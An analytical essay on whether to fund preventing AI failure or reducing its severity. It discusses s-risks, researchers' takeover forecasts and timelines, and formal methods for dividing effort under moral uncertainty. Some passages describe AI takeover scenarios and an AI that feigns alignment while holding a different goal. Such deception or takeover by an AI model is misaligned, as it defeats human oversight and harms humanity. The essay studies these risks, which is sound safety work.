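DiGiovanni is less optimistic and points out that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent a large increase in the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong about farm animals. Digital minds may seem even stranger to people than animals do. A commenter on the 2023 post added that people might reflect carefully and still accept vast suffering for the sake of greater happiness, or endorse harsh retribution. The commenter compared this to AIs that want to fill the universe with paperclips but first reflect at length on whether to make them green or blue.

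People might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that there is a 20% chance the universe already contains things people would come to care about, and that people would then spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on reducing harm there. They also assume that people spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on directly opposed ones. Humanity would then remove about twice as much harm as it created. DiGiovanni considers 10 to 1 the highest ratio that the evidence supports, and at that ratio humanity would create more than twice as much harm as it removed. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their own numbers wild guesses, so we can't use them to establish whether human control lowers R, but the result depends heavily on people's motives.

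### Whether people in control would reflect

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. If so, q would be high for any reasonably good start. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the full version of their case against the maxipok rule, MacAskill and Assadi consider reasons why civilisations might converge this way and find them inadequate.

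The most promising reason is that personal wants are easier to satisfy than moral ones. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

100 × ln(x) + y

where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. The value of another unit spent on themselves falls as x grows, and once x reaches 100 they do better to give the rest away. Someone with 1,000 units would give away 90%, and someone with a million would give away 99.99%. If future people are extremely rich, even a weak wish to do good could direct most of the universe's resources.

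But some selfish wants may never be satisfied. People might want to live as long as possible or collect galaxies for the sake of owning them. Many people might each want to be the richest, and each would then need ever more to stay ahead. Those who do spend nearly everything on their ideals might have the wrong ideals and, for example, build endless temples to their god.

Concentrated power makes convergence even less certain. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of changing their mind. AI that obeys its makers could help such a person stay in power. The rest of humanity would then lose the ability to correct mistakes as completely as in an AI failure, although this would not be one.

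How people prevent AI failure can therefore change how much option value they preserve. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from terrorism from 1% to zero, but whose authoritarian rule would make every later period 5% less valuable. This government would lower the expected value of the future from 99% to 95% of its full value. In the running example at equal weights, a unit of prevention would do no good overall if it lowered the value of the future without AI failure by about 0.25%. A safety plan that gave one company or government lasting power could easily lower it by that much.

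MacAskill and Assadi suggest delaying permanent decisions, for example by putting renewal clauses in treaties on digital minds or temporarily banning claims to territory in space. They also want to distribute power over advanced AI so that no single country or company dominates. Distributed power protects against one bad ruler, but if future people learned that expansion was a mistake, they would have to stop every group from expanding, and distributed power makes that harder.

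## Why many alignment researchers put prevention first

Most people who work on AI failure spend their time on prevention. Anyone who weighs happiness and suffering equally has a strong reason to do so, because prevention also preserves the chance of a good future. Alignment researchers often give other reasons, some of which could persuade someone who cares mainly about suffering. No survey shows how common each view is, so the best evidence is what prominent researchers and organisations have said.

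### What they say about outcomes worse than extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement to the book, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they predict that a superintelligence built on the current path would probably leave galaxies as "empty and lifeless places". Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI burns the biosphere for fuel, tears apart stars and fills galaxies with vaguely human-shaped puppets that perform strange dances. Neither the puppets nor the AI can feel anything, so there is no suffering or enjoyment.

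Another supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, argues that such an AI would not keep people around because humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and because the AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. The Redwood Research author who put an 85% probability on at least a small motive to spare humans disagrees with the second reason. Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent failure by having humanity back off from building superintelligence for the foreseeable future.

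A 2025 Lawfare review of the book calls its central thesis unproven because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman AI. All three doubts concern the probability of failure, P, not its severity, S.

In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Paul Christiano measured AI risk by the expected share of humanity's potential that would be lost, and guessed that failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. In an online exchange about s-risks, he also guessed that they were about 100 times less likely than existential catastrophes and that the available ways of reducing them were perhaps ten times less effective.

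Multiplying those guesses gives a factor of 1,000. Only someone who thought such an outcome more than 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary existential catastrophe would then conclude that work on s-risks does more good than prevention. Christiano agreed that someone who put the ratio at a million to one should focus mainly on s-risks, but thought that responsible reasoning about moral uncertainty would lead away from such an extreme ratio. Christiano also thought that research to understand s-risks better was probably worth some resources even for people with more ordinary values, and found it much more attractive than any direct measure known at the time.

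In its profile *‘S-risks’* (2022), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours said it focused on extinction partly because it guessed that outcomes worse than extinction were much less likely, though there was so little research that the likelihood was hard to know. It also knew of fewer openings for high-impact work on s-risks than on its top problems, and thought fewer than 50 people worldwide worked explicitly on s-risks. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours listed loss of control as a core problem and s-risks as an emerging priority.

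These reasons affect different parts of the model, and only some of them could change with new evidence.

| Reason for preferring prevention | Kind of reason | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness counts for nearly as much as suffering | Values | Lowers the suffering weight, w |
| The worst outcomes are rare | Facts | Lowers S |
| Nobody has a reliable way to make failure less severe | Facts | Lowers softening's rate, r_S |
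| Failure may be only a few years away | Facts | Lowers the rates of slow work |
| A particular researcher is trained in alignment | Personal skill | Raises that person's own r_P |

Someone might work on alignment for the last reason alone and still think that funders should pay for much more work on making AI failure less severe. We can therefore infer little about what people believe from how many of them do each kind of work.

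### Why the worst outcomes may be rare

Minds that suffer are very specific arrangements of matter. If an AI's goal has nothing to do with minds, the arrangement that best achieves it will probably contain neither misery nor joy. For example, an AI whose goal was to make everything it saw white would cover the universe in white surfaces.

A related argument treats alignment as a problem of information. An AI would need a long and exact description of what people value to build a wonderful world, and almost the same description with the sign reversed to build a hell. Tools too crude to convey the first description are therefore also too crude to convey the second, and an AI built with them ends up with some unrelated goal and kills everyone quickly. An AI would deliberately build a hell only if developers' tools almost worked, so on this view near misses are a real danger, but only within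 a narrow range of technical ability.

The argument has a gap, because an AI might learn human values in detail to appear aligned while having a different goal. It would then contain a description of those values even though developers had failed to make them its goal. A cruel regime could also obtain good tools, and its victims' suffering would then count towards R, the residual suffering, rather than S.

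Neither argument covers suffering as a by-product. In Soares's parable, the machines that spread through space do "mind-like computations" without experiencing anything. But Sotala and Gloor suggest that some of an AI's workers might feel pain, in which case the universe would not be lifeless. Christiano replies that even a negative utilitarian should care only about optimised suffering, meaning suffering produced on purpose and as efficiently as possible, because it would far exceed any by-product. Conflict was the only specific route to optimised suffering covered in the exchange that made sense to him. If he is right, most proposals for making an indifferent AI's factories less painful address a small share of S.

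A person's values determine how much the rarity of the worst outcomes matters. Suppose these outcomes cause nearly all the suffering in failed futures and are ten times rarer than the running example assumes. S falls from 1 to about 0.1, while the upside, V, stays at 100. The suffering weight at which softening overtakes prevention rises from 50 to about 500, which means many more people should prefer prevention.

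For a person who counts only suffering, softening keeps its threefold lead over prevention at a lower S, provided R is zero. If S falls below R, prevention does harm by that person's measure. The prediction that AI failure would leave the universe empty is a reason to prevent it only for people who value what a living universe would contain.

### The Effective Altruism Forum debate

In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do the most good with limited resources, held a week-long debate on a similar question. Users considered the statement that, on the margin, reducing the chance of "our" extinction is better than increasing the value of futures where "we" survive. *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* explained that they could place their avatars on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and attach their reasons. The organiser's round-up,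 *Best of: Existential Choices Week*, shows the final vote as an image, without a written count or average.

Many commenters in the *Discussion Thread* favoured reducing extinction risk because they doubted that anyone could improve the long-term future in another way. Several thought that improving good futures mattered more but was much harder. Others thought that the effects of extinction were unusually easy to predict because extinction is permanent. Commenters on the other side often said that a future full of suffering would be worse than no future, or that rich and influential people were already working to prevent extinction.

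One argument for putting prevention first was that some new technologies may be most dangerous in their early years, so people should first make sure humanity survives and improve the future afterwards. The person who made this argument also gave the main objection to it, that superintelligence is the technology most likely to cause extinction, and its arrival may also be when someone sets the values that shape the future. In that case, work on improving the future could not wait until survival was secure.

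Even a clear result in the vote would not have shown how people compare prevention with softening. A footnote defined "we" as intelligent life originating from Earth, which includes AI. If an AI killed every human and spread through space, "we" would have survived, so preventing that takeover and making it less cruel would both count as improving a surviving future. One voter called this definition a departure from common sense, ignored it and agreed fairly strongly with the statement. On that voter's reading, preventing a deadly takeover counts as reducing extinction, but making it less cruel counts on neither side, because humanity still dies out.

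The organiser considered changing the footnote so that a takeover by an AI without consciousness or moral value would count as extinction. Another participant objected that people who disagreed about which minds mattered would then also disagree about what counted as extinction. In *jackva's quick takes*, a forum user criticised the exercise because few projects differ predictably in whether they prevent extinction or improve the future. Alignment research, for example, may do both.

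The doubts about tractability still apply to making AI failure less severe. If people can hardly influence a future that humans run, they may find it even harder to influence one run by a hostile or indifferent AI. But an AI that kept its goals might preserve a trait its developers gave it, whereas a surviving civilisation could undo today's reforms.

### How soon failure could come

One participant in the debate put the chance of extinction within five years above 50% unless people did more to prevent it, and expected many opponents to change sides if they shared that estimate. Estimates of the time left have fallen sharply since then.

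The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has repeatedly shortened its timelines. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then shortened the forecasts only slightly. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

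Christiano's view has also changed. In an earlier interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he put the chance of advanced AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In November 2026, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *‘Sock puppets’* (2026). That September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade, though he judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). In *The Problem*, MIRI's researchers expected an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone built smarter-than-human AI this decade.

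These forecasts are about different events. AI could outperform every expert without taking control, and a takeover might leave many people alive. Hubinger's figure also covers a decade, so it does not show how much of the danger comes in the first few years. But if Christiano is right, a project that needs ten years will probably finish too late.

### Whether urgency hurts softening more

Urgency can be added to the model by asking how many failures would still lie ahead when a project finished. Suppose half of all AI failures would happen within the next h years, half of the remainder within the following h years, and so on. Work that takes m years to mature can affect only a fraction

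2^(−m/h)

of them. The table multiplies the running example's rates by that fraction.

| Half of failures within | Prevention ready in 1 year | Softening ready in 1 year | Softening ready in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.95% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| 5 years | 0.87% | 2.6% | 0.75% |
| 3 years | 0.79% | 2.4% | 0.30% |

If both kinds of work take a year, the rate for softening stays three times the rate for prevention, however soon failure comes. Urgency favours prevention only if softening takes longer. Prevention has the higher rate when the extra delay is more than about 1.6 times h, which is a little under five years when h is three years.

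Whether urgency changes the final choice again depends on values. With equal weights for happiness and suffering, prevention was already 34 times as good as softening, so urgency can only strengthen the case for it. With a suffering weight of 1,000, softening was originally 2.7 times as good as prevention. But with h at three years, prevention that took one year would be about 2.9 times as good as softening that took ten.

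Some softening work could be done quickly. A company could honestly explain any harmful examples in its next training run, a step suggested by the results of Betley and colleagues. Backup goals would take longer because nobody has a tested design. Some prevention work is also slow, such as negotiating a treaty or developing a theory of how AI systems acquire goals. A funder who expects failure soon should therefore drop slow projects of both kinds before giving up on softening as a whole.

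Short timelines probably weaken the case for reducing severity more than the case for prevention today. Prevention has far more trained researchers and more methods that companies already use, while much of the work on severity is still trying to find out what would help. Forethought argued that building up neglected fields looked better if human-level AI was at least three years away, which is less likely according to the November forecasts.

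Christiano gave a different reason for postponing some work on s-risks. The best direct measure he could think of was to make civilisation less vulnerable to extortion, which seemed much less urgent than alignment because people could do it later if they kept control. But he made an exception for the case where alignment failed and left civilisation committed to a mistaken way of making decisions. The same exception applies to all work to make AI failure less severe, because people cannot put it off until after a takeover.

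Slowing AI development would help both prevention and work on severity. If h is three years, severity work that takes ten years can affect only about 10% of failures. A two-year halt that allowed safety research to continue would raise that share to about 16%, and the rate from 0.30% to 0.47%. People who want more time for slow severity work therefore have a reason to support the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want for other reasons.

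### Alignment researchers and s-risks

Some people who care mainly about suffering also support alignment work. Gloor thinks it is probably good from a downside-focused point of view, especially if researchers take precautions against near misses. Withdrawing from the work would not remove the risk of near misses, because AI companies would still try to align their systems.

Others think this support should have limits. DiGiovanni writes that solving alignment seems neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* warns that an AI aligned with today's values could lock in the neglect of suffering that those values permit. In the model, these objections mean that R may stay high even if P falls, and they support work on human values as well as softening.

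Gloor also argues that alignment researchers are best placed to reduce s-risks. The most promising measures depend on how developers design and train advanced AI, which alignment researchers understand better than most people who took up s-risks for moral reasons. For example, these researchers could look for ways to keep antisocial motives out of a model, or to stop an early system from reasoning about distant superintelligences that might threaten it. Gloor mainly addresses researchers who already think about how AI will change the world, and doesn't expect all of them to find s-risks important enough to work on.

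The best person for a job may still be more useful elsewhere. Suppose an alignment researcher could cut either P or S by 2% in a year, while a philosopher could cut P by 0.1% or S by 1%. The researcher is twice as good as the philosopher at reducing severity, but expected suffering falls by about 3% if the researcher works on prevention and the philosopher on severity, compared with 2.1% if they swap. If both worked on severity, expected suffering would fall by the same 3%, but the researcher's work on prevention also makes a good future more likely.

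The best division of work changes if technical skill matters more for softening. If the researcher could cut S by 6% instead of 2%, having both people work on softening would reduce expected suffering by about 7%, more than twice as much as the division that was best before. Nobody has measured such differences between people. Gloor also says it may be too early to design useful safeguards, and asks alignment researchers at least to watch for when it becomes possible, which they could do without leaving their current work.

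## Dividing effort under moral uncertainty

A funder may know all the arguments about happiness and suffering and still not know how much weight suffering deserves. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and they call the probability someone gives a moral view their credence in it. Suppose a funder has 90% credence that a unit of suffering counts as much as a unit of happiness (w = 1) and 10% credence that it counts 1,000 times as much.

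In the running example, with R at 0, a unit of effort gains 0.202 if spent on prevention and 0.006 if spent on softening, under the equal-weight view. Under the suffering-focused view, the gains are 2.2 for prevention and 6.0 for softening.

### How the unit changes the answer

The most popular method among philosophers is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which treats doubt about morality like doubt about facts. It averages each option's value across the moral views, weighted by credence. Softening scores 0.9 × 0.006 + 0.1 × 6.0, or 0.605, which is about 1.5 times prevention's score of 0.402, even though the funder is 90% confident in a view on which prevention is far better.

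This calculation measures everything in units of happiness. It assumes that the two views agree about the value of happiness and that the suffering-focused view makes suffering 1,000 times worse. The funder could just as well assume that they agree about suffering and that the suffering-focused view makes happiness worth a thousandth as much. The suffering-focused view's two gains then shrink to 0.0022 and 0.006. Prevention scores 0.182 and softening 0.006, a ratio of about 30 to 1 in favor of prevention. The results differ because the first calculation averages w, which gives a weight of about 101, while the second averages 1/w, which is equivalent to a weight of 1.1.

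The reversal resembles a puzzle about two envelopes, one of which holds twice as much money as the other. If yours holds $100, the other seems equally likely to hold $50 or $200, an average of $125, so swapping seems better. But the same argument would favor swapping if you had picked the other envelope.

Brian Tomasik's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* (Reducing Suffering) applies the puzzle to Jim, who has a fairly painless childhood and dies of cancer at 23. A traditional utilitarian thinks Jim's life held ten times as much happiness as suffering, and a negative utilitarian thinks the reverse. Suppose someone gives the two views equal weight. If they fix Jim's happiness at 10, his suffering is 1 on the first view and 100 on the second, and his life has an average value of −40.5. If they instead fix his suffering at 1, his happiness is 10 on the first view and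 0.1 on the second, and the average is about +4.

Factual uncertainty does not cause this problem if there is a common measure, such as dollars, but moral views have no common measure. Multiplying all of a view's values by 1,000 changes none of its recommendations, so there is no way to tell from the recommendations which set of numbers to use.

### What could fix the unit

Some doubt about w may be factual rather than moral. A funder who knows how good ordinary joy is, but not how intense torture feels by comparison, would naturally measure value in units of happiness, and averaging then favors softening. If they instead know how bad torture is but not how good the happiest lives could be, the natural unit is suffering, and averaging favors prevention. Reducing Suffering accepts averages of this kind and objects only to averages over different moral weights.

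*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* proposes human welfare as the fixed unit for comparing humans with other animals, because people understand the value of welfare through their own experience. This choice tends to favour animals more than the alternatives do. The proposal helps less here, since people have experienced both joy and pain and could use either as the unit.

Another approach rescales the views so that their values have the same spread. Variance normalisation equalises their standard deviations, and a simpler version sets each view's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. If the only options are prevention and softening, the gap in value between them becomes the same size on both views, so the choice depends only on credence. The whole budget goes to prevention, but it would go to softening if the suffering-focused view had a credence above 50%.

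The result can change when the funder adds an option that nobody would choose. With doing nothing as a third option, variance normalisation favours softening only if the credence in the suffering-focused view exceeds 58%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with a grant-maker who has three serious applications and receives a hopeless fourth one, for migraine research that would inject rats with random chemicals. The fourth application should not affect the choice among the other three. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest excluding any option if an alternative is better on one view and no worse on any other, then measuring the spread across the remaining options. This excludes doing nothing, so the threshold returns to 50%.

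### Following the most probable view

The funder could avoid comparing the two scales by acting on the most probable view. That method also puts everything into prevention, however much is at stake under the other view.

If the funder follows the most probable view, the split depends on how the funder counts views. Suppose the 90% consists of ten slightly different views, with weights between 1 and 2 and a credence of 9% each. The suffering-focused view, at 10%, is now the most probable, so softening gets the whole budget, although the funder's beliefs have hardly changed.

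*Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by Will MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, gives a further objection to following the most probable view. A judge called Julia is unsure which of three options is right. Her most probable view, with 35% credence, ranks A first, so following it would mean choosing A. But the other views, with 65% between them, rank A last, and every view ranks B first or second. For cases where views provide only rankings, the book recommends the Borda rule. On each view, an option scores a point for every option ranked below it, and the points are weighted by credence in that view. B gets 1.34 points, C 0.96 and A 0.70. With only two options, the Borda rule follows the majority of credence, so it also selects prevention in the running example.

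The philosopher Gustafsson argues that a person who follows the most probable view can make a series of choices that is worse, on every view they take seriously, than the opposite choices. The Borda rule and variance normalisation have the same problem.

### Parliaments

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability. He offered this as a rough metaphor, and the resulting division of effort depends on the parliament's rules. In the running example, 90 of 100 delegates would vote for prevention, so under simple majority rule all the effort would go to prevention.

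In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If prevention had 90% of the votes, a single vote on the whole budget would give it a 90% chance of receiving all the money, while separate votes on many small grants would divide the money roughly 90 to 10.

### Bargaining between views

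Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave out the voting and imagine that representatives of the views negotiate. They adapt a standard solution from economics, which chooses the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are the option's values on the two views, p₁ and p₂ are the credences, and d₁ and d₂ are the values if the negotiation fails. Suppose failure leaves each side with the option it likes least. If a fraction x of a small budget goes to prevention, the funder has to maximise

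(0.196x)^0.9 × [3.8(1 − x)]^0.1

The gaps between prevention and softening on the two views are 0.196 and 3.8. They change the height of the curve but not the position of its peak, so the choice of unit no longer matters. The peak is at x = 0.9, so prevention gets 90% of the money and softening gets 10%.

However, the result depends on what happens if the negotiation fails, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no single natural answer to that. If the funder would then do nothing, the suffering-focused representative gains a lot from prevention, so prevention gets the whole budget. Softening would get a share only if the suffering-focused view had a credence above about 36%.

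Under the method, dividing the money 90 to 10 is also exactly as good as holding a lottery in which prevention has a 90% chance of receiving everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy with the lottery.

The best split can also depend on whether the funder makes decisions one at a time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who finds utilitarianism and common-sense morality equally plausible. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to efforts to prevent extinction. The donation matters more under utilitarianism, while the choice about killing matters more under common-sense morality. If Jenny treats the choices separately, bargaining recommends a coin toss for each. If she considers them together, it recommends letting the two die and funding the efforts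 to prevent extinction, which is nearly ideal on both views.

In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to expected choiceworthiness with rescaled views. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call the comparison an open question.

### Shares that the views can trade

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) start from the idea that a person with 10% credence in a view should spend 10% of their resources as it recommends. They imagine a market in which a representative of each view owns that view's share. The representatives spend their shares separately unless they can agree on a plan that each of them prefers.

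Suppose a joint project cuts P by 0.7% and S by 2.1% per unit, making it 70% as effective at each task as specialised work. It is not the best option on either view, but the representatives would agree to replace the 90 to 10 division with about 77% for prevention and 23% for the joint project. This raises the average gain per unit from 0.182 to 0.189 on the equal-weight view and from 2.58 to about 3.0 on the suffering-focused view.

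Bargaining also stops the representatives from undoing each other's work. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is torn between a view that favours creating happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. If she split her savings between them, half would pay for fertility treatment and half for contraception, with no net effect. Malaria nets are good on both views, so she should buy those instead.

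Something similar could happen with AI if R were 2, because prevention would then do net harm at a weight of 1,000. The suffering-focused representative might spend 10 units obstructing prevention and cancel 10 of the other side's 90 units. Both sides would do better if those 20 units went to softening.

Some choices can't be divided. If a backup goal costs half the budget, a 10% share won't pay for it. Kaczmarek and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to give each representative a lottery ticket, so the suffering-focused view would have a 10% chance of deciding how to spend the whole budget. The other is to choose the option most likely to win that lottery, which here is prevention. They disagree among themselves about whether choosing at random is acceptable.

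### Division with and without moral doubt

Falling returns can make dividing a budget the best choice even without moral doubt. The table compares a budget small enough for returns to stay constant with the earlier example of 150 new units, where past effort was 100 units on prevention and 10 on softening.

| Method | Small budget | 150 units with falling returns (prevention / softening) |
|---|---|---|
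| Certainty that w = 1 | All to prevention | 150 / 0 |
| Certainty that w = 1,000 | All to softening | 107 / 43 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, happiness as the unit | All to softening | 131 / 19 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, suffering as the unit | All to prevention | 150 / 0 |
| Most probable view | All to prevention | 150 / 0 |
| Variance normalisation | All to prevention | 150 / 0 |
| Bargaining, with each side's worst option if talks fail | 90% / 10% | 146 / 4 |
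| Shares equal to credence | 90% / 10% | 135 / 15 |

Someone certain that suffering deserves 1,000 times the weight should still give most of the 150 units to prevention. With a small budget, only the last two methods divide the money, and they do so purely because of moral uncertainty.

With diminishing returns, the share of effort that goes to softening under bargaining falls from 10% to about 3%. The first few units of softening achieve much of what the suffering-focused representative could hope for, so it has less reason to demand more.

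### Whether the shares are arbitrary

Credence measures how likely a view is to be true, and it isn't obvious why that should determine the view's share of a budget. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) proposed an earlier version of the market approach. One reader objected that a theory of moral uncertainty should explain how credence affects decisions instead of assuming the answer. In the bargaining formula, credence acts as bargaining power, but a view's share of the budget need not match its credence.

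One reply is that the shares are only a starting point, since the representatives can trade whenever both would gain. The shares also don't depend on how the funder counts views. If the funder divides the equal-weight view into ten versions, those versions still get 90% of the money in total.

Dividing the budget in proportion to credence also limits the influence of extreme views. Suppose the funder is 99.99% confident that suffering and happiness deserve equal weight, and gives the remaining 0.01% to the view that suffering deserves a million times the weight of happiness. If happiness has the same value under both views, maximizing expected choiceworthiness would put all of a small budget into softening, whereas a proportional division would put in 0.01%. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this resistance to fanaticism as an advantage, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not sure that fanaticism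 is a mistake.

The same limit can make shares respond too little to changes in opportunities. If softening became 100 times as effective, the suffering-focused view would still start with 10% of the money, but this would not matter because the equal-weight representative would also choose softening. The problem arises when softening improves greatly but remains slightly worse on the equal-weight view. The shares then stay the same despite the improvement, and only a trade can move more money to softening.

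The funder must also decide whether to apply the shares to the world's total effort or to their own budget. If prevention receives 27 times as much effort as softening worldwide, softening has less than 4% of the total. A funder who wanted softening to have 10% of the world's effort would give it their whole budget until it reached that level. Kaczmarek and colleagues apply the shares to a person's own resources, which would give softening only 10% of this funder's money.

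### Mixed portfolios without personal doubt

People who are certain of their own values may still have reason to support a mixture of work. Under an approach it calls "worldview diversification", the funder Coefficient Giving sets aside money for several worldviews, each of which combines moral positions with beliefs about the facts. Kaczmarek and colleagues find the funder's stated rationale imprecise. A foundation could use the same approach to settle disagreements among its staff, even if each of them was certain of their own views.

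Rethink Priorities built a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that lets users enter a range of values for each assumption and see the range of results. A funder could use it to compare projects under each moral view, but would still need one of the methods above to turn the comparisons into a budget.

People with different values can also trade, which Toby Ord named "moral trade" in 2015. Suppose Ann holds the equal-weight view and is choosing between two alignment projects. The first cuts P by 1%, while the second cuts P by 0.98% and also makes failures 0.5% less severe. If Ann chooses the second project, she achieves about 1.5% less value by her own values than with the first, but for Ben, who gives suffering a weight of 1,000, the second is 43% more valuable.

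Ben could do the same for Ann when choosing a fail-safe. One design cuts S by 3% but makes a laboratory slightly careless, which raises P by 0.05% of its value. Another cuts S by 2.9% and doesn't affect P. If Ben chooses the second, he also gives up about 1.5%, but the project changes from slightly harmful to slightly beneficial on Ann's view. Each of them gains far more from the other's choice than they lose from their own.

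Such trades need some trust, because Ann can't easily check which fail-safe Ben would have chosen without the agreement, and people could exaggerate their objections to get better terms. People would get some of the same benefits without negotiating each trade if they generally avoided large harms to other people's values when doing so required little sacrifice.

In 2018, Gloor proposed a similar portfolio for people unsure whether to focus on preventing bad futures or creating good ones. It would contain many projects that look valuable on both views and few that greatly harm one side for a small benefit to the other. Gloor's candidates included AI strategy, safety work that guards against the worst failures, international cooperation and greater concern for the suffering of nonhuman minds. A project that is bad on one view could still qualify if it did enough good on the other. Gloor suggested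 weighing such cases with variance normalisation and an imagined moral parliament.

Gloor thought people with settled views should also give more weight to projects that serve other widely held values, and less to projects that damage them. They could agree to support each common view according to how likely people would be to adopt it after long reflection, so that nobody would have to complete that reflection alone. But they would have to forecast where other people's thinking would lead, and a correct view that few people would reach would get little support.

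By 2023, Gloor was applying the idea to everyone who works on the long-term future. He argued that people don't need to agree on how much suffering matters if together they support a package that makes successful alignment more likely and lowers s-risks overall. They then don't have to settle whether alignment work alone raises or lowers those risks. In the earlier near-miss example, alignment work raised expected suffering from 0.200 to about 0.206, and adding one unit of softening would bring it down to just under 0.200. Ann and Ben could then both support the package, though Ben would still prefer to spend all the money on softening.
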